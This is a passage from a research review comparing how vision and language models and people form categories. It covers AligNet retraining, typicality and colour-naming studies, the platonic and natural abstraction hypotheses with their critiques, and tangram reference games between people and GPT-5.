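*s*(*i*, *j* | *c*) = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*(*c*) *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the lists of numbers for two pictures, and *A*(*c*) is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context picture. As a simplified example, suppose the cart has a value of 0.6 for "animal" and 0.8 for "vehicle", while the dog has 1 for "animal" and the canoe has 1 for "vehicle". With both weights at 1, the cart's similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog. If using the deer as context raises the weight of "animal" to 1.5 and lowers that of "vehicle" to 0.5, the cart's similarity becomes 0.4 to the canoe and 0.9 to the dog. These weights work much like the attention weights in Nosofsky's model of how people learn categories.

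The researchers tested the method on more than 125,000 human choices. The AligNet version of SigLIP scored 57.1% without adjustment, 59.5% after a general adjustment to the task, and 68.5% with context. Adding context therefore raised the score by 9 percentage points, a relative gain of 15%. The original SigLIP reached 68.2% with context, so AligNet made little difference there. It made a large difference for a plain image classifier, which scored 53.9% with context in its original version and 67.2% in its AligNet version.

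These scores may overstate how well the method captures people's shifts of attention. Participants had seen a central picture, the context, surrounded by eight others, and chosen the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each choice into sets of three by adding one rejected picture to the two chosen ones and treating it as the odd one out. The correct answer was therefore always a picture that the participant had judged less similar to the context. A model could do well just by finding the picture least like the context, without regrouping the three as people do.

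### Are more capable models easier to understand?

If capable models developed human-like categories, people might find it easier to work out what the models respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with 377 participants and six models: two ordinary classifiers and four general-purpose models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). The researchers split each model's activity into thousands of features, each responding to a particular kind of thing in a picture. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture or described it in words.

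On the clicking test, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, the general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80, while the classifier of the same size scored 86. People also agreed less with each other when they described the general-purpose models' features. They were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for both clicking and agreement, so people may wrongly believe they understand what a model is responding to.

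Models that classified pictures more accurately were not easier to understand. They tended to be harder to understand on the clicking test, with a correlation of −0.48, but with only six models this could easily be chance. Features were easier to understand if they responded to a small part of the picture. Models were also easier to understand if their broad groupings resembled people's, with a correlation of 0.84 on THINGS. On the three-level test from the AligNet study, the correlation was 0.71 and not statistically significant. How closely a model matched people on fine distinctions had no clear relationship with how easy it was to understand.

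### Where the mismatch comes from

Vision models already seem to contain broad categories. The AligNet teacher improved because of a transformation that could only shift, stretch and mix the numbers SigLIP already computed. SigLIP's representation must therefore have contained much of the information needed to group things as people do, but given it too little weight. Mehta and Bonner saw something similar when they derived four broad categories from AlexNet, an early classifier. The categories overlapped in AlexNet's own representation but were clearly separated in a network trained on them.

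The training objective probably explains much of this. In standard training on 1,000 categories, the penalty depends only on the probability the network gives the right category. Mistaking a husky for a malamute can therefore bring the same penalty as mistaking it for a teapot, and nothing directly rewards the network for keeping dogs closer to fish than to teapots. The best evidence for this comes from Mehta and Bonner, who changed the labels but kept the pictures and the networks the same. Training without labels often has a similar effect, since many such methods teach a model to tell individual pictures apart.

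The choice of training pictures seems to matter less for broad groupings than for the preference for texture, which it clearly affected. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on Ecoset, a collection meant to reflect the things people encounter in life, also matched human judgements poorly. Adding language was not enough to fix this either. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and pictures and have since been replaced by newer versions, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but worse than the AligNet models. Earlier research found that models trained on captions or on large, varied collections match people better than other models. But these models differ from the others in both their data and their objectives, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

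Even with a better training objective, retraining could take a model further from some people's concepts. AligNet learned from answers pooled across people, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures.

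## Do language models group meanings as people do?

Text contains much information about how people group things. For example, writers call both dogs and fish animals, and seldom mention either alongside teapots. A language model might therefore learn the broad categories that many vision models represent only weakly.

### Everyday objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, two 2023 models that much stronger ones have since replaced. Each model answered the same 4.7 million THINGS questions that people had answered. Gemini received pictures, as the people had, but GPT-3.5 could not process them, so it received each object's name and a short definition.

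Du and colleagues then described each object by its weights on 66 dimensions, with much the same method that Mahner and colleagues used for a vision network. Most of the dimensions were easy to label, for example as "animal-related" or "food-related". The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number that earlier work had found in people, so the matching number is not a finding.

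To test whether the dimensions contained familiar categories, the researchers averaged the positions of the known members of each of 18 categories. They then assigned each remaining object to the category with the nearest average, much as a learner who stores prototypes would. This method chose the right category for 83.4% of objects using GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3% using Gemini's and 87.1% using people's. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time.

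The dimensions themselves matched less closely. Each model had 66, and 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That threshold is lenient, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variation. The dimensions also described the models less completely than they did people. In predicting new choices, they got 91% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling for people, but only 74% for each model.

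People used colour and shape more than the models did. Their dimensions included "white", "red" and "tubular", which had no counterpart in either model. The models divided things into narrower categories, and GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks. GPT-3.5 lacked colour dimensions partly because it was given definitions, and a definition of "mug" doesn't give the colour of the mug in the photograph. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the particular pictures brought the model closer to people. But Gemini was given the pictures themselves and still had no dimension for red or black.

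Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap across about 4,400 words. The models matched people's ratings well on qualities such as emotion, but poorly on how strongly people associate a word with the senses or body movements. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with additional training on images.

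Language alone still seems to teach a model a good deal about objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had models infer concepts from information in the prompt. The resulting representations predicted people's judgements and matched patterns of activity in the human brain.

### Category boundaries and typicality

A model could group robins and penguins as birds without representing robins as the better example. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 models for both kinds of knowledge. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They read each model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, instead of asking the models questions.

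In the first test, a program grouped the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. The researchers scored the overlap between the clusters and the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They report averages of about 0.45 for the embeddings that enter a model and 0.55 for those from its best layer. Larger models did no better in English. BERT-large, with 340 million adjustable connections, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size.

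The lower of these averages is doubtful. In the study's own detailed results for input embeddings, BERT-large scores only 0.16 to 0.27, depending on the set of items, and most newer models score less than 0.1. The models seem to recover human categories better than chance, but it is hard to say how much better.

For typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". They then correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. Some of the results for input embeddings were:

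| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Word2Vec is a much simpler program from 2013 that learns one list of numbers per word. Llama and Qwen can write a paragraph about penguins, while Word2Vec can't generate text at all. The low correlations may therefore reflect which part of the models the researchers examined as much as what the models had learned. Later layers combine a word's input embedding with information from the rest of the sentence. But the layers that best separated the categories generally did even worse on typicality.

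The embeddings could also contain information about typicality that has little effect on how close two embeddings are overall. The AligNet researchers found something like this in vision models, where reweighting the existing numbers greatly improved the match with people. Shani and colleagues did not reweight the embeddings before comparing them.

### Asking a model or reading its numbers

Du and colleagues compared the two methods on two open models, using 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, which handles pictures and text, similarities based on its answers correlated at 0.70 with people's, while similarities based on its internal numbers correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The difference for Qwen2-VL may be large because the researchers took its internal numbers from the part that processes pictures, whereas its answers also drew on the part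 that processes language.

When researchers ask models directly, the answers do show graded knowledge of categories. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examined 64 general statements such as "birds fly" and asked models how likely a member of each category was to have the feature. The answers correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.85, depending on the model. These questions were not about typicality, but knowing how common each feature is among birds goes much of the way towards judging a robin more typical than a penguin. The embeddings therefore probably understate what the models can do. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same models to rate the typicality of Rosch's items, though a good score might partly reflect memory, since psychology textbooks have used robins and penguins as examples for decades.

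In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They questioned the models rather than examining their layers because nobody has a general way to tell which layer corresponds to human knowledge of meaning, and because questions give people and models much the same test. They built a similarity space from each model's answers and compared it with people's by Procrustes matching.

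Larger models matched people better, but size made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for other properties. The strongest predictor of a close match was *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. This result is hard to interpret because a model without that training may know that a lion is an animal but still answer questions badly. If so, instruction tuning made the models better at showing what they know, and may or may not have also brought their groupings closer to people's.

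Training on images did not help in this study, although it seemed to help GPT-4. Few of the models tested had been trained on images, and the questions used only words, whereas Du and colleagues had given Gemini images of the objects.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly also produces less varied answers than asking a group of people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) collected the words that models associate with 490 cue words. The models' answers varied less than those of 100 people, even when the researchers made the models' word choice more random. Models whose answers varied less tended to give more typical human answers. A model can therefore closely match the average person while missing most of the variants of a concept that Marti and colleagues found.

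### Figurative language

Results also depend on how finely researchers compare answers. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had students and models rate 240 sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. Half the sentences were ordinary, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or in Gen Z slang ("This food is gas"). The other half were altered versions that lacked the relevant quality or made no sense.

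The researchers compared the ratings in two ways. First, they averaged the ratings for each kind of sentence and correlated the models' averages with people's. Then they applied representational similarity analysis, with distances between sentences based on all 40 ratings. These are the overall results with the second, stricter version of the instructions:

| Model | Average ratings | Distances between sentences |
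|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar ratings can come from different underlying representations. But both columns come from ratings, and the study didn't examine the models' internal representations. Averaging can also produce a gap like this without any deeper difference. Suppose people rate one joke 9 for funniness and another 3, and a model does the reverse. Both average 6, so the first measure would show perfect agreement on that question, but the second would detect the disagreement about the jokes.

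It is also unclear how much better a model could have done. The researchers estimated a ceiling by comparing two halves of the human participants, but the paper gives the correlation between the halves' distances as 0.95 or more in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 across the kinds of meaningful sentences, so if the lower ceiling is right, it came close to people on some of them.

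The newest model in the study, Gemma 4 31B, matched people more closely than Gemma 3 27B did on distances between sentences, scoring 0.71 versus 0.59 for sarcasm and 0.69 versus 0.43 for slang. For emotional sentences, however, the match fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the Gemma models. The study had only 20 meaningful sentences of each kind, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

### The trade-off between compression and meaning

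A vocabulary has to leave things out. English speakers can see far more shades than they have common words for, and a language with a word for every shade would be very hard to learn. The *information bottleneck*, a method from information theory, measures how well a vocabulary balances simplicity against precision. Suppose a speaker wants to communicate a colour *U*. She has a mental representation of it, *M*, and chooses a word, *W*. The best vocabulary is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

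*F* = *I*(*M*; *W*) − *β* × *I*(*W*; *U*)

*I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, or how much its words reveal about what the speaker has in mind (*M*). The second is its accuracy, or how much they reveal about the actual colour (*U*). The number *β* sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. People cannot perceive or remember a shade exactly, so *M* is spread over similar colours.

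For example, take four equally common shades: dark red, light red, dark blue and light blue. Suppose the speaker's representation of each shade puts a 70% chance on that shade and 30% on the other shade of the same hue.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Dark" and "light" | 1 | 0.12 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.12 |

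A vocabulary of "red" and "blue" is no more complex than one of "dark" and "light", but it is much more accurate because it puts shades that the speaker might confuse under the same word. Using four words doubles the complexity and adds little accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if *β* is above about 8.4. If *β* is below 1, the best vocabulary has a single word. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, point out that such a system counts as optimal but is useless in practice. A vocabulary can therefore score well by being accurate for its complexity, even if it makes too few distinctions.

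### Colour words in people and models

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, found that colour naming across languages comes close to the best possible trade-off. Languages differ in how many distinctions they make, and changing *β* alone reproduces much of that variation. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that names for containers are also close to optimal.

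Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models a standard set of 330 colours, as numbers or as pictures, and asked them to choose an English name for each from a fixed list. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to English speakers' naming. Many other models made fewer distinctions than English speakers do. Llama 3.3 70B did poorly despite being larger than Gemma. A few models divided the colours in ways that resembled languages with far fewer speakers.

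Models could do well on this test by repeating what English texts say about colours. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore ran a second experiment with invented words, based on one that Jing Xu and colleagues had run with people in 2013. They assigned the words to the colours at random. A model saw a small sample of the labelled colours and then labelled all 330. Each later round used a sample of the previous round's answers as its examples. If the learners are Bayesian and share a prior, the vocabulary eventually reflects that prior and not the initial random labels.

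The four models in this experiment turned the random vocabularies into efficient ones that looked more like human languages, mostly within about four rounds. Gemini's vocabularies covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while those of Gemma, Llama and Qwen became simpler. This simplification may have more to do with learning from long prompts than with colour. With 14 words, a model had to generalise from 84 examples at once, and most of the models immediately defaulted to a simple system.

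Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories that goes beyond imitating their training data. The prompts described each colour only as three numerical "features", but the models may have recognised the numbers as colours, because colour codes of this kind are common online. A further test supports this suspicion. Gemini struggled when it was given pairs of numbers that stood for the size of a circle and the angle of a line in it. Imel and Zaslavsky think this is because no text connects such numbers with what the circles look like. When Gemini was given pictures of the circles instead, it did develop compact categories, so the bias is probably not limited to colour, although the researchers did not test whether those categories were efficient.

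### Why human categories can look inefficient

Shani and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about people. They scored groupings with a formula adapted from the information bottleneck:

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* × (average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category)

*X* is the item, *C* is its category, and a lower score is better. Shani and colleagues set *β* to 1 and found that clusters made from the models' embeddings always scored better than human categories. They concluded that models compress meaning aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance.

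The two analyses measure different things. Zaslavsky and colleagues judged colour words by how well they convey colours in a space based on human perception. Shani and colleagues had no such outside standard, so they measured distances in each model's own embeddings. They also created the models' clusters with k-means, which searches for groups that minimise the squared distances between items and their group's centre. The second term of *L* measures these same distances, and the first term depends only on how many items each group contains.

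The comparison therefore favours the models' clusters from the start. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the sparrow at 0, the dog at 1, the penguin at 9 and the dolphin at 10.

| Grouping | Complexity | Average squared distance | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and dog; penguin and dolphin | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Birds; mammals | 1 | 20.25 | 21.25 |

The human categories score badly when distances are measured in the model's space. But if a person places the sparrow at 0, the penguin at 1, the dog at 9 and the dolphin at 10, the human categories score better than the model's clusters, because each grouping is efficient in the space it came from. The finding about *L* therefore mostly confirms that human categories differ from the models' clusters, which the overlap scores had already shown. To find out whether people's categories of furniture or fruit are inefficient for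 people, researchers would have to measure distances in a space built from human judgements.

Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept inefficient categories in return for more flexible reasoning. In support, they report that *L* did not predict how well 13 models did on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (correlation −0.20). But a study of so few models could easily miss a moderate relationship, and comparing models provides little evidence about why people have the categories they do.

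Models might still make fewer distinctions than people, even if this formula cannot show it. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) consider the colour studies alongside Shani and colleagues' results and conclude that language models compress more than people do. The colour experiments support this for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, whose invented vocabularies became simpler than many human ones, but Gemini kept as many distinctions as human languages do.

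## Will AI systems come to share human concepts without being made to?

Retraining vision models on human judgements brought their groupings closer to people's. Some researchers think capable systems will develop human concepts even without such training, because any good learner would find much the same categories in the world. This claim could mean that models become more like each other, that they become more like people, or that they use the structure they share when they act. Most of the evidence is about how similar models are to each other, but cooperation depends more on how similar they are to people and on how they act.

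### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and models trained on either will gradually learn to represent that world.

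Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for one, which narrows the range that general-purpose models can use. Larger models are also more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large models from fitting the same data in complex ways that differ from model to model.

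They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it gives to observations *a* and *b* approaches

log [P(*a*, *b*) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] + a constant

If boats appear in 5% of scenes, the sea in 10% and both in 4%, they appear together 0.04 ÷ 0.005 = 8 times as often as they would by chance. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 2.1. If every event has exactly one photograph and one description, the descriptions occur together exactly as often as the photographs do, so a model trained on either learns the same similarities.

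Real photographs and descriptions do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in free speech. They suggest that models will converge only as far as their data contain the same information.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented pictures more alike than weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures closest to it in the vision model's representation, and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model's. The score is the average share of items that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of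 ten. Chance would give 0.01. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

In one of their studies, they estimated how similar colours are from language models and, separately, from how often colours occur together in photographs. Both sets of estimates roughly reproduced the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* starts from physics instead of neural networks. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims: most physical systems affect distant things only through a small part of their detail, people's everyday concepts summarize that part, and many kinds of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

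For example, to predict what a gear does to the rest of a gearbox, an engineer needs its angle of rotation but not the positions of its atoms. If *X* is the full detail of a system, *S*(*X*) is the summary and *Y* is something far away, then

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *S*(*X*))

Someone who knows the summary therefore learns nothing more about *Y* from the remaining detail. Wentworth thinks chaos is a major reason for this. If balls bounce around a sealed box without losing energy, any uncertainty about their starting positions grows until nobody can predict where they are. Only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain predictable, and these are the quantities that describe a gas.

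Learners with different goals should still find such summaries, because information that affects many distant things is likely to affect whatever a particular learner cares about. Replying to comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth added that natural abstractions are mostly separate from each other, with no continuous range in between. On this view, people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but any two people who have one will not have slightly different versions of it. This would help explain how people learn a word from a few examples, since they would have few meanings to choose from. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the ten or more variants of common nouns that researchers have found among Americans, unless those people agree on what a finch is and differ only in what they associate with it.

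Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim and said the tools to test it did not yet exist. He proposed simulating physical systems in detail, calculating which information reaches distant parts, and checking whether people recognise the resulting summaries as their own concepts.

### A common structure across kinds of data

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that embeddings learned separately from text, images, sound and brain recordings have a common structure. In a study by Kaarina Aho and colleagues, a simulated learner that already knew some words had to match two new words to two new pictures. It chose the pairing that best preserved the new items' similarities to the words and pictures it knew. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Other evidence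 is much weaker. In a comparison of word similarities in two language models with those in the brain activity of people listening to stories, the correlations averaged only 0.06 and 0.09.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a common structure but deny that it reveals the fundamental structure of reality. The word "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, although there are no dragons. They think the structure is common because people produce the texts, pictures and recordings, so things that occur together in human experience also occur together in all three. They add that the structure could partly come from the training methods, how human brains work or conditions on Earth. Cameras, for instance, record the light that human eyes can see. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to inferring a single underlying reality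 from similarities between models.

If shared concepts come from human data, that would help cooperation, because models could learn human concepts from what people have written and photographed, whether or not nature favours those concepts. But there would then be little reason to expect human concepts in a system that learns mainly from other kinds of data. Agreement between models trained on human text would also be weak evidence for Wentworth's claim about learners in general. Large groups of people converge on labels that many members would have thought of anyway, and models trained on much the same text may converge in a similar way.

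### Different concepts for the same world

People with very similar brains have developed different concepts for the same task. One commenter on Wentworth's post describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge for emergencies, although it may not exist. The navigators found maps drawn from above extremely hard to understand. Differences in bodies may matter even more. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, such as a tick's world of heat or a bat's world of echoes.

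Another commenter separated the claim that useful summaries exist from the stronger claim that each phenomenon has only one natural summary. Wentworth's box of balls illustrates the difference. The pressure of such a gas is two thirds of its energy divided by its volume, so someone who describes the gas by its pressure, volume and number of balls can predict exactly as much as someone who uses energy instead of pressure. But if two boxes have the same energy and different volumes, their pressures differ, and the person who uses energy will see a likeness that the other does not. Each can translate the other's description, so Wentworth could reasonably say that they share an abstraction. They might still generalise a new word differently after hearing it applied to a few boxes.

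The hypothesis is also more plausible for some concepts than for others. A concept of trees may depend mostly on trees, but a concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts, which have a long evolutionary history. And a capable system could find useful concepts that people lack, just as some ancient cultures lacked the number zero.

### How much of the convergence comes from the measures?

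These objections show that concepts can differ, but they don't show how much the concepts of current models differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what models are converging on. Several re-analyses from the same year give reasons for more caution.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can score higher on similarity just because of their size. Larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which inflates CKA scores. They also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match.

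To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and calculated the best match again. They did this many times and took as their threshold *τ* a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(*s* − *τ*) ÷ (1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*

where *s* is the original score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. Their corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.27, so the large model's advantage disappears.

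Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between capability and shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

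Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree only broadly even on which items are neighbours. Among about a thousand pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption naming the same make. When the researchers enlarged the pool from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two kinds of model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times higher than chance, but pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the pool instead of a fixed number of neighbours.

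Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions brought the two kinds of model closer, but Koepke and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They also found that recent language models did not continue the original trend when they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued with tests of common sense and text prediction.

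*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that convergence extends beyond local structure. The researchers joined all the items in each model's space with the shortest possible network of links, and found that more capable models generally shared more links. Agreement weakened when the links also had to be similar in length. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

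Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction for size. The highest score on shuffled data may come from a different layer than the highest real score, so the correction may subtract one layer's chance level from another layer's score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this mismatch reversed the trend in CKA from strongly upward (0.68) to strongly downward (−0.85), although the family had only three sizes. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they studied. Convergence in overall structure therefore remains an open question.

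The trend in shared neighbours can also depend on how extreme values are handled. Huh and colleagues limited them before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for the middle layers of another model family, BLOOMZ, the trend went from 0.84 to −0.92. The best-supported finding is that vision and language models agree on broad groupings far more than chance would predict. It is much less certain that they agree more as they become more capable.

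### From other models to people

Models could become more alike without becoming more like humans. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the platonic hypothesis to predict that, if brains also represent the structure that models are approaching, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains.

Comparisons with people's judgements give limited support to the idea that AI systems will come to share human concepts just by becoming more capable. Models have clearly learned many human categories without any training on similarity judgements. But size had no clear effect of its own on how closely language models matched people's judgements. Vision models matched them better after training on broader categories or retraining on human judgements. If capability alone were enough, these training choices should matter less.

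Shi and colleagues give a mathematical reason why differences in learning objectives might keep mattering even with more data. They studied an artificial world of 256 items, in which two kinds of learners used different objectives to learn which items occur together. With up to 268 million examples, none of the 96 pairs of learners ranked all the distances among eight of the items in the same order, but with 17 billion, 94 pairs did. The distances themselves still differed, and the researchers proved that no amount of data would remove that difference in this world. People and AI systems learn for different purposes, so a similar difference could persist between them, though real networks did not always behave as the theory predicted.

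### From shared structure to action

Even if an AI system's concepts closely matched a human partner's, the match would help the partner only if the system used those concepts when acting. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their representations were similar even though they reasoned differently. The similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The paper compares this to mammals, whose brains process visual edges in similar ways although different species plan and move very differently.

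The same study reports that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612, and concludes that learning makes representations less alike. That conclusion may be too strong, since untrained networks can score highly on CKA simply because they receive the same inputs.

Huh and colleagues found that language models whose representations were closer to a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But more capable models could have both properties without either causing the other. To test whether a model relies on the shared structure, researchers would have to alter that structure and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Retraining vision models to group things as people do comes closest to such a test, and the retrained models classified new pictures better. But researchers had deliberately added the human structure,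 so the result does not show that models use human-like structure they develop on their own.

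## Can a person and a language model settle on shared names?

Two people who keep referring to the same odd-looking figure soon agree on a short name for it. If a person and an AI system could do this too, they would not need closely matching concepts at the start, because they could reach enough agreement along the way. Researchers test this with the same kind of reference games they use to study people. These games also show whether a system uses its concepts, which a similarity score does not measure.

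*Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025) tested human pairs and pairs of AI systems over six rounds. The human pairs' accuracy rose from 78% to 96%. The AI pairs, built from five models of the time, stayed between 10% and 30%, although their directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate. Later in 2025, GPT-5 did much better, at least when paired with a copy of itself.

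### GPT-5 as a partner

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. They ran the model in October 2025 and published the study in February 2026. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, and each figure came up five times. One player, the director, described a figure, and the other, the matcher, tried to pick it out. Both then saw the right figure and the matcher's choice, and they swapped roles after every round. Of 168 students who signed up, 109 finished, and nobody told them whether their partner was a person. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus some about format.

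| Pair | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Words at first | Words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |

The AI pairs ended up more accurate than the human pairs, but hardly shortened their descriptions. They also reused more of their earlier wording. Jones and colleagues measured this by taking two successive descriptions of a figure and dividing the number of words they shared by the number of different words across both. "The leaping dancer" and "leaping dancer" would score 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. By the end, human pairs averaged 0.43, mixed pairs 0.30, and AI pairs about twice the human score.

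People cannot easily copy the AI pairs' method because they would have to remember ten descriptions of 56 words each, or 560 words in total, while a model can look up the exact text. Being copies of each other gave the AI partners no initial advantage, since they began at 56%, about the same as the mixed pairs.

The descriptions also differed in kind. Most of the human pairs' descriptions, 68%, were purely analogical, such as "the ice skater", and 12% were purely geometric, naming triangles and diamonds and their positions. Only 5% of the AI pairs' descriptions were purely analogical. Another 38% were geometric, and the rest mixed the two. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a name that GPT-5 did not take up. (A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the descriptions, so the exact shares depend on its judgement.)

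Human directors kept more of a description's wording if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did the same when its partner was another copy of itself, but showed no clear sign of doing so with a human matcher.

In a second experiment with 142 people, Jones and colleagues tested whether style alone explained the trouble. They told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by details of the head, arms and legs, and end as "leaping dancer" alone. Mixed pairs then used about as many words as human pairs, and GPT-5 kept more of the wording that had worked with people.

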